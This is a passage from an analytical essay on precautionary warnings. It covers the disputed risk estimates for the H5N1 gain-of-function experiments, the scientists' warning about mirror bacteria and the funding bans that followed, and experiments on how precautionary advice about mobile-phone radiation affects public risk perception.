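### Where the gap comes from

The dispute over the death toll affects the risk estimates much less than the dispute over spread. Fouchier thought a 60% fatality rate unrealistic, but even if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, his highest probability would give an average of 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year. Most of the gap between the estimates comes from the two factors of 100, which together reduce the chance of spread by a factor of 10,000.

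Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed both figures. From clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less contagious, far short of 100. They found no data to support Fouchier's figure for quarantine, which he had based on the reasoning that an isolated worker would meet at most one person instead of about a hundred.

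More importantly, quarantine and prompt treatment work only if somebody notices the exposure. Fouchier multiplied his factors as if each precaution would work whether or not the others had failed, but one unnoticed exposure would make several of them fail at once. In the CDC accidents, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless. Vaccination and quarantine at the laboratory that sent the material would not help someone infected at the laboratory that received it.

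Suppose that the laboratory catches nine in ten infections in time, and that the rest spread as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. The chance of spread then falls from 5–60% to 0.5–6%, a tenfold reduction, whereas Fouchier claimed a 20,000-fold reduction. If his better containment also cuts the infection rate tenfold, to 0.02%, the chance of a pandemic is between 1 and 12 in a million per laboratory-year. With the death tolls above, that gives an average of between 17 and 19,000 deaths per laboratory-year. The nine-in-ten rate is only an illustration, but Fouchier's result requires a detection rate extremely close to 100%.

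Fouchier's starting rate was also too low. Seeing no infections in n years is compatible with a yearly rate above 1/n. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n. So even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, finding no infections would be compatible with a rate of about 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier rejected. Laboratories at one of the NIH's institutes recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year, some 700 times Fouchier's starting rate. The difference is partly because his 70,000 person-years counted everybody with permission to enter a laboratory, however little time they spent there.

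Fouchier was right that an average rate is a poor guide to an unusually careful laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already listed this among several reasons their figures might be too high, and they reached the top of their range by assuming the worst at almost every step. Their estimate is still much easier to defend than Fouchier's. To claim a risk of once in 33 billion years, he had to be nearly certain that his calculation left nothing out, and it left out theft and sabotage.

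In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Lynn Klotz (2015), of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, showed how much the expected death toll depended on whether an infection spread. He accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year for the sake of argument. At that rate, thirty laboratories working for ten years would have a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. With Fouchier's rate, this gives an average of 14 deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill that many people.

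Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work, and that Klotz had ignored Fouchier's estimate of the chance of spread, about 1 in 100,000. Putting that figure into Klotz's calculation gives one death per laboratory every 700 years. Even if the two men agreed about infections, their estimates of deaths could still differ 10,000-fold.

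### Why no experiment could settle it

Nobody could ethically infect people with the virus to see whether it spread, so researchers used ferrets. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) notes that nobody had measured how well spread in ferrets predicts spread in people. Some supporters of the H5N1 experiments considered their most valuable result to be the proof that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but making the virus had created the hazard without proving what it would do in humans. The virologist Peter Palese, who had doubted the threat from H5N1, still considered that question open, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that governments had changed their preparations.

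Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that, if so, the experiments were also a poor guide to which natural viruses to fear, and providing that guidance had been a main reason for doing them. This is a good objection to the claimed benefits, but it hardly affects Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years, because the ferret argument contributed only a factor of 2 to it.

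Waiting for more data would not have helped much either. Fouchier pointed out that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. But if six laboratories had worked for the whole decade, they would have had an 89% chance of no infections even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year (0.998^60). It would take about 350 laboratory-years to have a 50% chance of seeing an infection, and one infection would still reveal little about the chance of a pandemic.

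Some of the factors could at least be estimated more precisely. For example, a laboratory could run drills to measure how often its staff miss an exposure. Fouchier had admitted that his tenfold reduction for better containment was an assumption, and told Klotz it needed further analysis. He also conceded vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study and that safety measures could not stop a malicious insider.

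The NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently, and received its assessment in April 2016. The biosecurity board considered the assessment alongside other evidence and in May recommended extra review for a narrow class of "gain-of-function research of concern". In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*, two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for more basic research on laboratory safety. According to a 2023 editorial, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, the controversy "was never resolved".

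### How the two sides judged each other

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for assessors with no personal stake in the result. Fouchier had an obvious stake, and disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent. He also knew things about his laboratory that outsiders did not, and said he could not disclose its security measures in detail. Scientists for Science had said such analyses were hard to do accurately. Six months later, Fouchier published one with an estimate specific enough to be compared with the age of the Earth.

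The exchange became personal. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that denials that the virus was so dangerous "seem to be designed to reduce perceived risk". Fouchier complained that his opponents presented "apocalyptic scenarios" as fact, although Lipsitch and Inglesby had published ranges and listed reasons they might be wrong. Fouchier cited an article on the apocalypse as a rhetorical device in the debate. Imperiale, who co-wrote that article, had earlier complained about Fouchier's changing account, so at least one prominent scientist was willing to criticise both sides.

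### From review to prohibition

The policies that followed relied on principles and expert review, with no agreed limit on the probability of a pandemic. They were modeled on a 2013 framework for H5N1 research, which required senior health department officials to review risky proposals and allowed researchers to make a more transmissible virus only if a similar one could evolve naturally. Epstein calls this condition the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never arise in nature has almost no protective value unless the virus escapes from the laboratory that made it. Applying the test also doesn't require settling the argument over infection rates, though someone still has to judge what could evolve.

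In December 2017 the health department ended the three-year funding pause by adopting a broader framework for enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A project's benefits now had to justify its risks. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to make the reviews public in advance. A new policy in May 2024 covered all federally funded work of this kind and kept the comparison of risks and benefits, but Epstein faults it for dropping the No Blue Sky principle.

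By then COVID-19 had changed the argument. Some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, perhaps after modification, while others thought the evidence favored an animal origin. In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), Goodrum and colleagues complained that "gain-of-function research" had become a synonym for reckless or sinister work. They said most virology could not make a pandemic more likely and that several layers of oversight covered the rest.

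*Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023) replied that Goodrum and colleagues had defended harmless research to protect the dangerous kind. It noted, for example, that they had cited vaccines made with altered viruses that cannot reproduce, when "there was never any concern of a Johnson & Johnson pandemic". It also criticized them for disparaging the idea that research might have caused COVID-19. Its complaint that work on enhanced viruses "did not prevent COVID-19" is weak, because few precautions prevent every disaster of the kind they address.

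The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 probably reduced trust in both sides. Virologists who vouched for the safety of their field were now also defending it against the charge that it had caused a pandemic, so their assurances carried less weight. Critics who had argued from accident rates found their case linked to an unproven claim about COVID-19. Knowing the origin would not settle the earlier dispute, however. A natural origin would not be evidence against a risk of 0.1% per laboratory-year, and a laboratory origin would show that such accidents happen but not how often to expect them in Rotterdam.

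In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy and banned federal funding for the most dangerous category of work, which had previously required review. The ban covers work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and the result could seriously harm society. It also covers mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. Work that only might produce such an outcome needs approval from a new independent board.

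The justification is also more absolute than before. The policy says that the potential benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the banned work as research that "can significantly endanger American lives", but the policy does not estimate how likely that is. The policy defines the banned research by its outcome, so Fouchier's main argument, that his laboratory is much safer than average, would not exempt his work. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training.

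Even Lipsitch, who had spent more than a decade asking for stricter rules, thought these could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

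The policy gives agencies 120 days in one passage and 180 in another to issue detailed guidance, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued that guidance and the new review system is running.

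## Mirror life: a warning about an organism that does not exist

The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for work on mirror organisms, although nobody has ever made one. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and dozens of these mirror molecules are drug candidates because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would be a living cell made entirely of mirror molecules.

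*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) warned that a mirror bacterium might spread through many ecosystems. Its 38 authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought such a bacterium was probably at least ten years away. Testing their warning directly would mean building one, and if they were right, a single escape could do permanent harm. Their case therefore rests on what biologists know about ordinary cells and isolated mirror molecules.

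### The argument and the evidence for it

The immune system recognises bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Receptors on immune cells fit those shapes as a left glove fits a left hand, so they would fit mirror molecules badly. Immune cells also cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies, but their enzymes struggle to cut mirror proteins. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. Some scientists fear that mirror bacteria would instead multiply in the body.

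Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. With few natural enemies, mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species and keep reinfecting plants, animals and people.

| Step | What experiments show | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria could feed themselves | Many ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness | Mirror bacteria could hold their own in the wild and inside the body |
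| Immune systems would miss them | Mirror proteins resist cutting and rarely provoke antibodies | A whole mirror bacterium would escape most defences in many species |
| Predators would fail | Viruses and digestive enzymes depend on handedness | Predators would not adapt in time |
| They would spread worldwide | Nothing directly relevant | They would behave like an invasive species |
| Countermeasures would fall short | Reversed versions of four antibiotics barely affect ordinary bacteria | New drugs would protect some people, but nothing could clear the environment |

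Symmetry makes some of these inferences safer than others. Chemistry works the same way when every molecule involved is reversed, so a mirror bacterium living on nutrients without handedness should grow just as its ordinary counterpart does. Kleinman and colleagues relied on the same principle in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*. They tested reversed antibiotics on ordinary bacteria, which should give the same result as testing ordinary antibiotics on mirror bacteria. One reviewer called this a reasonable proxy but said the conclusion "remains an inference". The inference is very strong for bacteria in a laboratory dish but weaker for an infected patient, whose own chemistry would not be reversed, and it covers only four drugs.

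Researchers can't use symmetry to test how the immune system would respond, because the equivalent experiment would need a mirror animal, so they have had to work with isolated mirror molecules. Stamper (2026), in *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, reports that most of the data come from older studies, whose samples may have contained some ordinary amino acids. Such contamination would tend to provoke an immune response, so cleaner experiments might find a weaker one, which would strengthen the warning. But Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, lists several defences that may still work, including proteins in the blood that attack microbes, though nobody knows how well.

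The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, a co-author of the warning, is "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist ordinary viruses, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). He also predicts that they would escape the immune system "completely or almost completely", a stronger claim than the experiments support. The warning of mass extinction depends on worldwide spread, which is the least tested step. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a workshop where participants were still asking whether mirror organisms could survive in nature at all.

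### How the warning was made

Two chemists briefly raised the danger in 1992, but few biologists took it seriously while mirror cells seemed impossibly remote. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The group included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists. They chose mirror bacteria, which might teach them about the origin of life and produce new drugs. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute.

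That year the charity Open Philanthropy, which had been looking into catastrophic biological risks, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists in the same hope, but none could reassure him. Relman, Szostak and others then asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

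Several people changed their minds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first thought the body would cope with a mirror organism because it can make antibodies against any shape. He grew worried when he considered the earlier steps, in which the body has to notice the invader. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had shared the NSF's initial grant for mirror-life technologies in 2019. She said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Glass realised that his two decades of work on synthetic cells might help someone build a mirror cell.

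The signatories also included the genome pioneers Craig Venter and George Church, and Thomas Inglesby, who had helped estimate the risk of the bird flu experiments. Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, other governments and the United Nations. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass said.

They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article so that other scientists could examine the reasoning in detail, which OpenAI's critics could not do with GPT-2. Publishing so much about the danger created an information hazard. But according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the report warned that well-intentioned research would probably produce mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. If so, keeping quiet would have delayed the danger without preventing it.

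The authors gave no probability of disaster. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and said most of them had started out sceptical. According to IFLScience, one of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, told the public that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. Not giving a number kept them out of a dispute over numbers like the one that followed the bird flu papers, but it also left readers to guess how worried to be.

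### What the authors asked for

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and denying it funding. They also wanted steps to stop anyone producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror components. They held this view even for bacteria with engineered safeguards, because a malicious scientist could remove the safeguards and laboratories have accidents.

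They proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research or medicine, and said most work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness should continue. They also encouraged studies of how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, as long as these didn't involve building a mirror bacterium or its key precursors.

Their position would hold "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it, as the Wingspread statement did for other hazards. The article doesn't specify what evidence would be compelling. A strong immune response to complex mirror molecules would weaken the argument about infection, but no safe experiment could show how a living mirror bacterium would fare in the ocean, so if everyone obeys the ban, nobody may ever learn whether it was necessary.

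Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised on gene editing, told the National Academies workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is "a veiled call for prohibition". Adamala and colleagues were at least open about wanting a prohibition. They could still have named experimental results that would make them reconsider, so that sceptics would know what they had to show.

### Objections

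Some scientists doubt that the organism would be so dangerous. One objection concerns glycans, the sugar molecules that coat cells. Natural glycans come in both left- and right-handed forms, even on microbes that cause disease, and the immune system can recognise both. It might therefore detect a whole mirror bacterium more easily than experiments with mirror proteins suggest. This is probably the best technical objection, and researchers could test parts of it with mirror glycans alone.

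A reviewer of the study by Kleinman and colleagues objected that mirror bacteria would be as badly adapted to us as we are to them. Many bacteria cause disease using molecules that fit their host's, and the mirror versions would not fit. The Science article had already answered that bacteria multiplying unchecked inside the body could kill without such molecules. James Smith, one of the article's authors, pointed out at the workshop that people born missing just one important immune pathway often die young. These cases show that ordinary bacteria can kill people with weakened immunity, but not that mirror bacteria would grow as well as ordinary ones.

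Others argued that predators would adapt. The online post *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation* noted that a few bacteria can already consume mirror glucose and that many organisms have enzymes for converting mirror amino acids. A commenter replied with a passage from the technical report saying that even a tiny worm needs dozens of enzymes to digest bacteria and might take millions of years to evolve a mirror set. The post's author thanked the commenter and added a note directing readers to the reply.

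Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror organisms will arrive soon or do much harm if they do. He told Ornes that among threats to humanity they rank "about position 382 on my list". He also said that so much is unknown that the risk is very hard to assess, which is difficult to reconcile with such a precise ranking.

The most persistent complaint is that the warning will hold back useful research. Writing in Nature, Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, a leading maker of mirror molecules, compared early restrictions to banning alternating current before cities had electricity (Zhu, 2025). His group had spent nearly four years making a single mirror protein fragment, and he considered a mirror organism well beyond present science. He proposed that regulators wait until someone assembles a self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness, which would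 still leave time to regulate mirror cells. Waiting would allow better-informed rules, but by then more researchers and companies might depend on the work that regulators wanted to stop.

Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes two people who run companies developing mirror-molecule drugs. Sven Klussmann warned against restricting research "too early", and David Van Valen called most of the concerns "overblown". Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity specialist who later criticised the July 2026 policy, supported discussing the risks but said that bans on research and funding put "the cart before the horse".

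The authors reply that they had exempted mirror molecules from the start. The exemption covers most such work, but it becomes unclear for mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins. Zhu wants one because it could greatly speed up drug discovery. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks the remaining path to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks the gap would still be vast. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested at the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

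### From meetings to funding bans

The authors had promised further discussion, and some of them set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to support it. The fund's backers include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025. The fund also paid for the National Academies workshop that September and sponsored a session for immunologists in April 2026. Much of the apparent momentum therefore came from the people who had issued the warning, though they invited critics too.

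Other bodies reached similar views without the fund's involvement. The British government's science office held a roundtable in January 2025, and that July a UNESCO bioethics committee drafted a call for a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. UNESCO has since recommended a moratorium but cannot enforce it. Germany's biosafety committee recognised the possible risks while supporting research on mirror drugs. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which also supports the fund, said it would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe.

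In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for "red lines" well before a mirror organism becomes feasible. The American funding ban came four months later, and that same month Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported that no group was known to be trying to create one. In November, Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, were still explaining the basic idea to officials who might be new to it. Their employer, the research organisation RAND, paid for the guide, though one of them had also signed the Science article.

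Later accounts dropped some of the authors' caution. They had written that mirror bacteria "could pose unprecedented risks" and that the foreseeable benefits were limited. The UN board described the risks as "extraordinarily high", and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Mirror Life Webinar* said mirror organisms were not expected to have any benefits. No experiment in the intervening months justified this extra confidence. Journalists had similarly made OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2 sound like certainty, but with mirror life official bodies did it too.

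### Why so many scientists accepted the warning

Researchers' warnings are more credible when they have given up a project of their own because they think it is dangerous. Adamala's change of mind is more persuasive than a warning from someone who never wanted to build mirror cells, just as Fouchier's assurances about his own laboratory were less persuasive than an outsider's would have been. But her sacrifice was limited, because mirror bacteria were a distant prospect and the article protected the work on synthetic cells that she and Glass were already doing. Most of the other authors gave up even less. The sacrifice is good evidence that the authors were sincere, but it doesn't show that they were right about the ecology.

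The low cost of restraint probably explains more. Suppose that never making mirror bacteria would cost the world $10 billion in lost medicines, and that a release would do $10 trillion of damage. Both numbers are invented, and the second is far below the cost of the feared extinctions. The cost-loss rule would favour a ban if creating the bacteria carried more than a 0.1% chance of such a release. Someone who found the glycan objection fairly convincing could still support a ban for this reason.

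If banning mirror ribosomes also cost $10 billion but lowered the chance of disaster by only 0.01 percentage points, it would avert an average of $1 billion in damage and would not be worth it. Esvelt rejects this kind of trade-off, saying that the risk of losing humanity's whole future "is not worth any small fraction of the economy". Taken literally, this statement would justify banning almost any research remotely connected to mirror life, including work on drugs that might save many lives.

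Scientists' reactions fit the explanation based on how much a precaution requires people to give up. Even Zhu thinks it should be uncontroversial to prohibit creating anything that could endanger health or the environment. Serious resistance begins with limits on funding and on mirror ribosomes, which would require people to give up something they are working on. The authors and their sacrifice are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The evidence could explain part of it, since a mirror ribosome is not itself dangerous in the way a living mirror bacterium might be.

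It helped that no product existed. Nobody could say the authors were advertising their own invention, as critics had said of OpenAI, and no company had customers or investors waiting for a mirror bacterium. That may change. Glass told Noema he could imagine a drug company one day promising to build mirror life that was "completely safe" and asking the public to trust its containment.

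## Mobile phones: experiments on how the public reads precautionary advice

Researchers can test how precautionary advice affects the public's view of mobile phone radiation, whereas nobody can find out how the public would have seen GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it without a warning. They give people a text about phone radiation, add precautionary advice to some copies at random, and ask everyone how dangerous they think the radiation is. Only chance decides who reads the advice, so a large enough difference between the groups is almost certainly due to the advice. Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019), in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, found 14 studies of such advice, and others have followed.

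### Why authorities advised caution

Phones and their base stations, or masts, communicate through radiofrequency electromagnetic fields. Heating is the only biological effect of these fields that scientists have consistently found, according to *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025). Many countries have adopted internationally recommended exposure limits, and nobody has established any harm below them. Scientists are less sure about the effects of many years of heavy use and the effects on children. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified phone radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", a category for cases where a causal link is credible but chance or bias could explain the evidence.

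Many national authorities responded with advice. *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (2018), a dissertation by the psychologist Christoph Böhmert (also published as Boehmert), reviews their policies and cites a count in which health authorities in 20 of 35 countries recommend precautions. Germany's radiation protection office, for example, suggests using a headset, keeping calls short, texting instead, and not phoning where reception is poor.

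These measures cost very little. If a headset costs €20 and someone values avoiding a brain tumour at €1 million, the cost-loss rule favours buying the headset when the probability of a tumour is above 1 in 50,000, provided the headset works. Some officials also hoped that precautions would calm a worried public. The World Health Organization does not give this advice. It sees its job as preventing established harms and leaves precautions to national authorities.

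### The Innsbruck experiments

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether people take precautions as reassurance that somebody is managing the risk or as a sign that the risk is real.

In October 2003, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. About three quarters of them also read about one of three precautions: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, demands by local communities to keep masts away from places such as schools, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter where people spend long periods. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt by "electrosmog" on a scale from 1 to 7.

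Each of the three precautions was associated with higher ratings, though for the advice to keep exposure low, the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Which precaution text people read accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings. The texts probably caused the difference, because before reading them the groups had not differed in how they rated six other hazards, including smoking and nuclear power.

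The first experiment did not measure trust, but a second one did, with 84 people in March 2004. The precaution it described was involving residents in deciding where masts should go. People who read about this had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health, but did not feel significantly more threatened. The difference in trust was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither experiment found that precaution both raised concern and lowered trust, although later summaries often say it did.

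The wording may also explain part of the result. Participants learned that communities were demanding protection, or that local authorities wanted residents to have a say. Either statement suggests that people close to the problem were dissatisfied with the official limits, and participants may have reacted to this disagreement as much as to the precaution.

### Larger samples and smaller effects

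In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) studied 639 people at two Swiss universities. Later papers list the study among those in which precautions raised perceived risk, but Böhmert reports that it found no effect on trust.

*When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) tested responses to information about precautions in nine countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers compared five versions of the information, and varied how they framed it and whether participants rated phones or masts first. All 3,902 participants were students of social sciences or humanities. Reading about precautions raised perceived risk in some countries and formats but not others, and the effects were weaker than the researchers had expected. They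 found no evidence that precautions reassure people.

Boehmert and colleagues pooled the experiments in their review and found that precautionary information raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (plausible range 0.05 to 0.26) and that of masts by 0.17. With an effect of 0.16, the average person who read the advice would perceive more risk than about 56% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the advice had no effect.

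An effect this small helps explain the patchy results from the nine countries. Each country contributed about 430 students, or about 87 for each version of the information. A comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect of 0.16 less than one time in five, so the countries where the researchers found no effect may not differ from those where they found one.

Some of the effect may come from reading about radiation at all. In a Swiss experiment, Cousin and Siegrist (*Cell Phones and Health Concerns*, 2011) gave people booklets with or without precautionary advice. Concern about phones rose and was still higher two weeks later, and leaving out the advice made no significant difference. However, according to Böhmert, 54% of those who read the advice were inclined to change how they used their phones, compared with 35% of those who did not.

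### Do people become anxious or ill?

People who rate a threat higher on a questionnaire are not necessarily much distressed by it. In *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones* (2017), Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues gave 298 university students a text with or without precautions. Students who read the precautions were no more anxious afterwards than the others. The effect of the precautions on perceived threat depended on the students' gender and how anxious they generally were. After further work, Boehmert concluded that advice mainly affects people with low anxiety, though results for such subgroups have been inconsistent.

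Another worry was that advice might make people feel ill through a nocebo response, in which someone develops symptoms because they expect them. Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues tested this with 137 people in Karlsruhe in 2017 (*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses*). Participants read the German radiation office's information about wireless networks, with or without its precautionary advice. They then sat in a shielded room for six two-minute periods, in front of an antenna that beeped and flashed but transmitted nothing.

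Overall, 61% believed they had sensed the field at least once. Symptoms increased slightly in both groups, by 0.12 points on a four-point scale with the advice and 0.09 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who had considered wireless networks dangerous before the experiment reported more symptoms.

The researchers call this a robust sign that the advice does not trigger nocebo responses, which is a little too strong. People who read the advice thought they had sensed the field in 2.1 of the six periods, compared with 1.5 for the others. The difference could be chance, but 137 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The study also missed some of the people most likely to react, because several potential volunteers declined when they heard what it was about, saying they were exposed enough already.

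### Trying to write advice that does not alarm

If advice raises concern, authorities may be explaining it badly. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) tried two improvements on 1,717 Australians, recruited by quotas for age, gender and region to resemble the general population.

The advice alone had little effect on how dangerous people thought phones were, so there was little to correct. People who read only that the limits were safe rated the danger during a phone call at 4.21 out of 7, and those who also read the advice rated it at 4.35. The researchers reported that they could not replicate the earlier effect. However, the difference is about 0.10 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.26, so the result is consistent with both no effect and the review's average of 0.16. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.16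 takes about 600 people per group, and this experiment had about 280.

One revised version explained that the advice was for people who were already concerned and did not reflect evidence of harm. This was supposed to make the advice more consistent with the statement that the limits were safe, but perceived danger did not change significantly. The researchers had not checked whether people found the new version more consistent, so the wording may have failed to make it seem so, or greater consistency may not reduce perceived danger.

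The other improvement was to explain that the precautions work because exposure falls steeply with distance and a person's own phone usually exposes them to more radiation than masts do. People who read this had more faith in the precautions, as the researchers intended. But they also rated phones as more dangerous for anyone who takes no precautions, at 5.05 instead of 4.55, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. Their rating of the danger with precautions hardly changed. This is a sensible response to the explanation, because if a headset removes most of the exposure, holding the phone to one's ear must add a lot.

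### The 5G studies

Two recent experiments used radiation from 5G networks as their example and compared Germany with Greece, where people worry more about such radiation. The same team ran both in spring 2024, using online panels and texts adapted from the two countries' radiation authorities. The team attributed the texts to a fictional agency so that existing opinions of those authorities would not affect the results.

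In an experiment published in 2025, Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues tested how 727 Germans and 721 Greeks responded to precautionary advice about mobile phones. The advice did not make people significantly more worried in either country. It raised only the perceived danger for someone who takes no precautions, from 3.21 to 3.56 in Germany. The team describes this as a German effect, but the Greek rating also rose, from 4.40 to 4.64, an increase that narrowly missed significance. Trust in the authorities did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

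The larger experiment had 2,169 participants and a third group, whose members read the advice along with an explanation of the word "precaution". They learned that prevention deals with established risks, whereas precaution deals with uncertain ones. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, expected simple advice to raise concern and lower trust, and the explanation to undo some of the damage. These were the average answers on scales from 1 to 7:

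| | No advice | Simple advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the radiation | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger without precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger with precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing one's own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
| Consistency of the text | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.36 |

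Of the three measures of risk, simple advice again raised only the perceived danger without precautions, by 0.27 standard deviations. It also made people more confident that they could reduce their exposure. People who read the explanation rated the risk significantly higher on all three measures than people who had read no advice, by 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations.

The researchers warn that such explanations might backfire, but their data show more clearly that the explanation didn't help. The group that read it did not differ significantly on any measure from the group that read only the simple advice. The explanation also made the text longer, and readers may have taken the length itself as a sign that the matter was serious. They spent about nine minutes on the survey, compared with six and a half for people who read no advice.

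Worry varied far more by country than by text. The Greeks' average worry was 4.30 and the Germans' 2.55, a gap almost six times as large as the biggest difference between the texts.

The fall in trust among 84 people in Innsbruck did not recur in the Swiss study or the two 5G studies, which had over 4,200 participants between them. This may be because the Innsbruck texts described what officials and communities were doing, whereas the 5G texts told people what they could do themselves. The researchers think personal advice may make people feel less helpless. But they have not compared the two kinds of precaution in one experiment, and the 5G studies also avoided the loaded word "electrosmog".

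### How people get from precaution to danger

Wiedemann and Schütz proposed that people treat a precaution as a cue. People cannot assess the radiation themselves, so when they see that somebody thought it worth acting on, they infer that it may be dangerous. They can make this inference even if they fully believe the reassurance that comes with the precaution.

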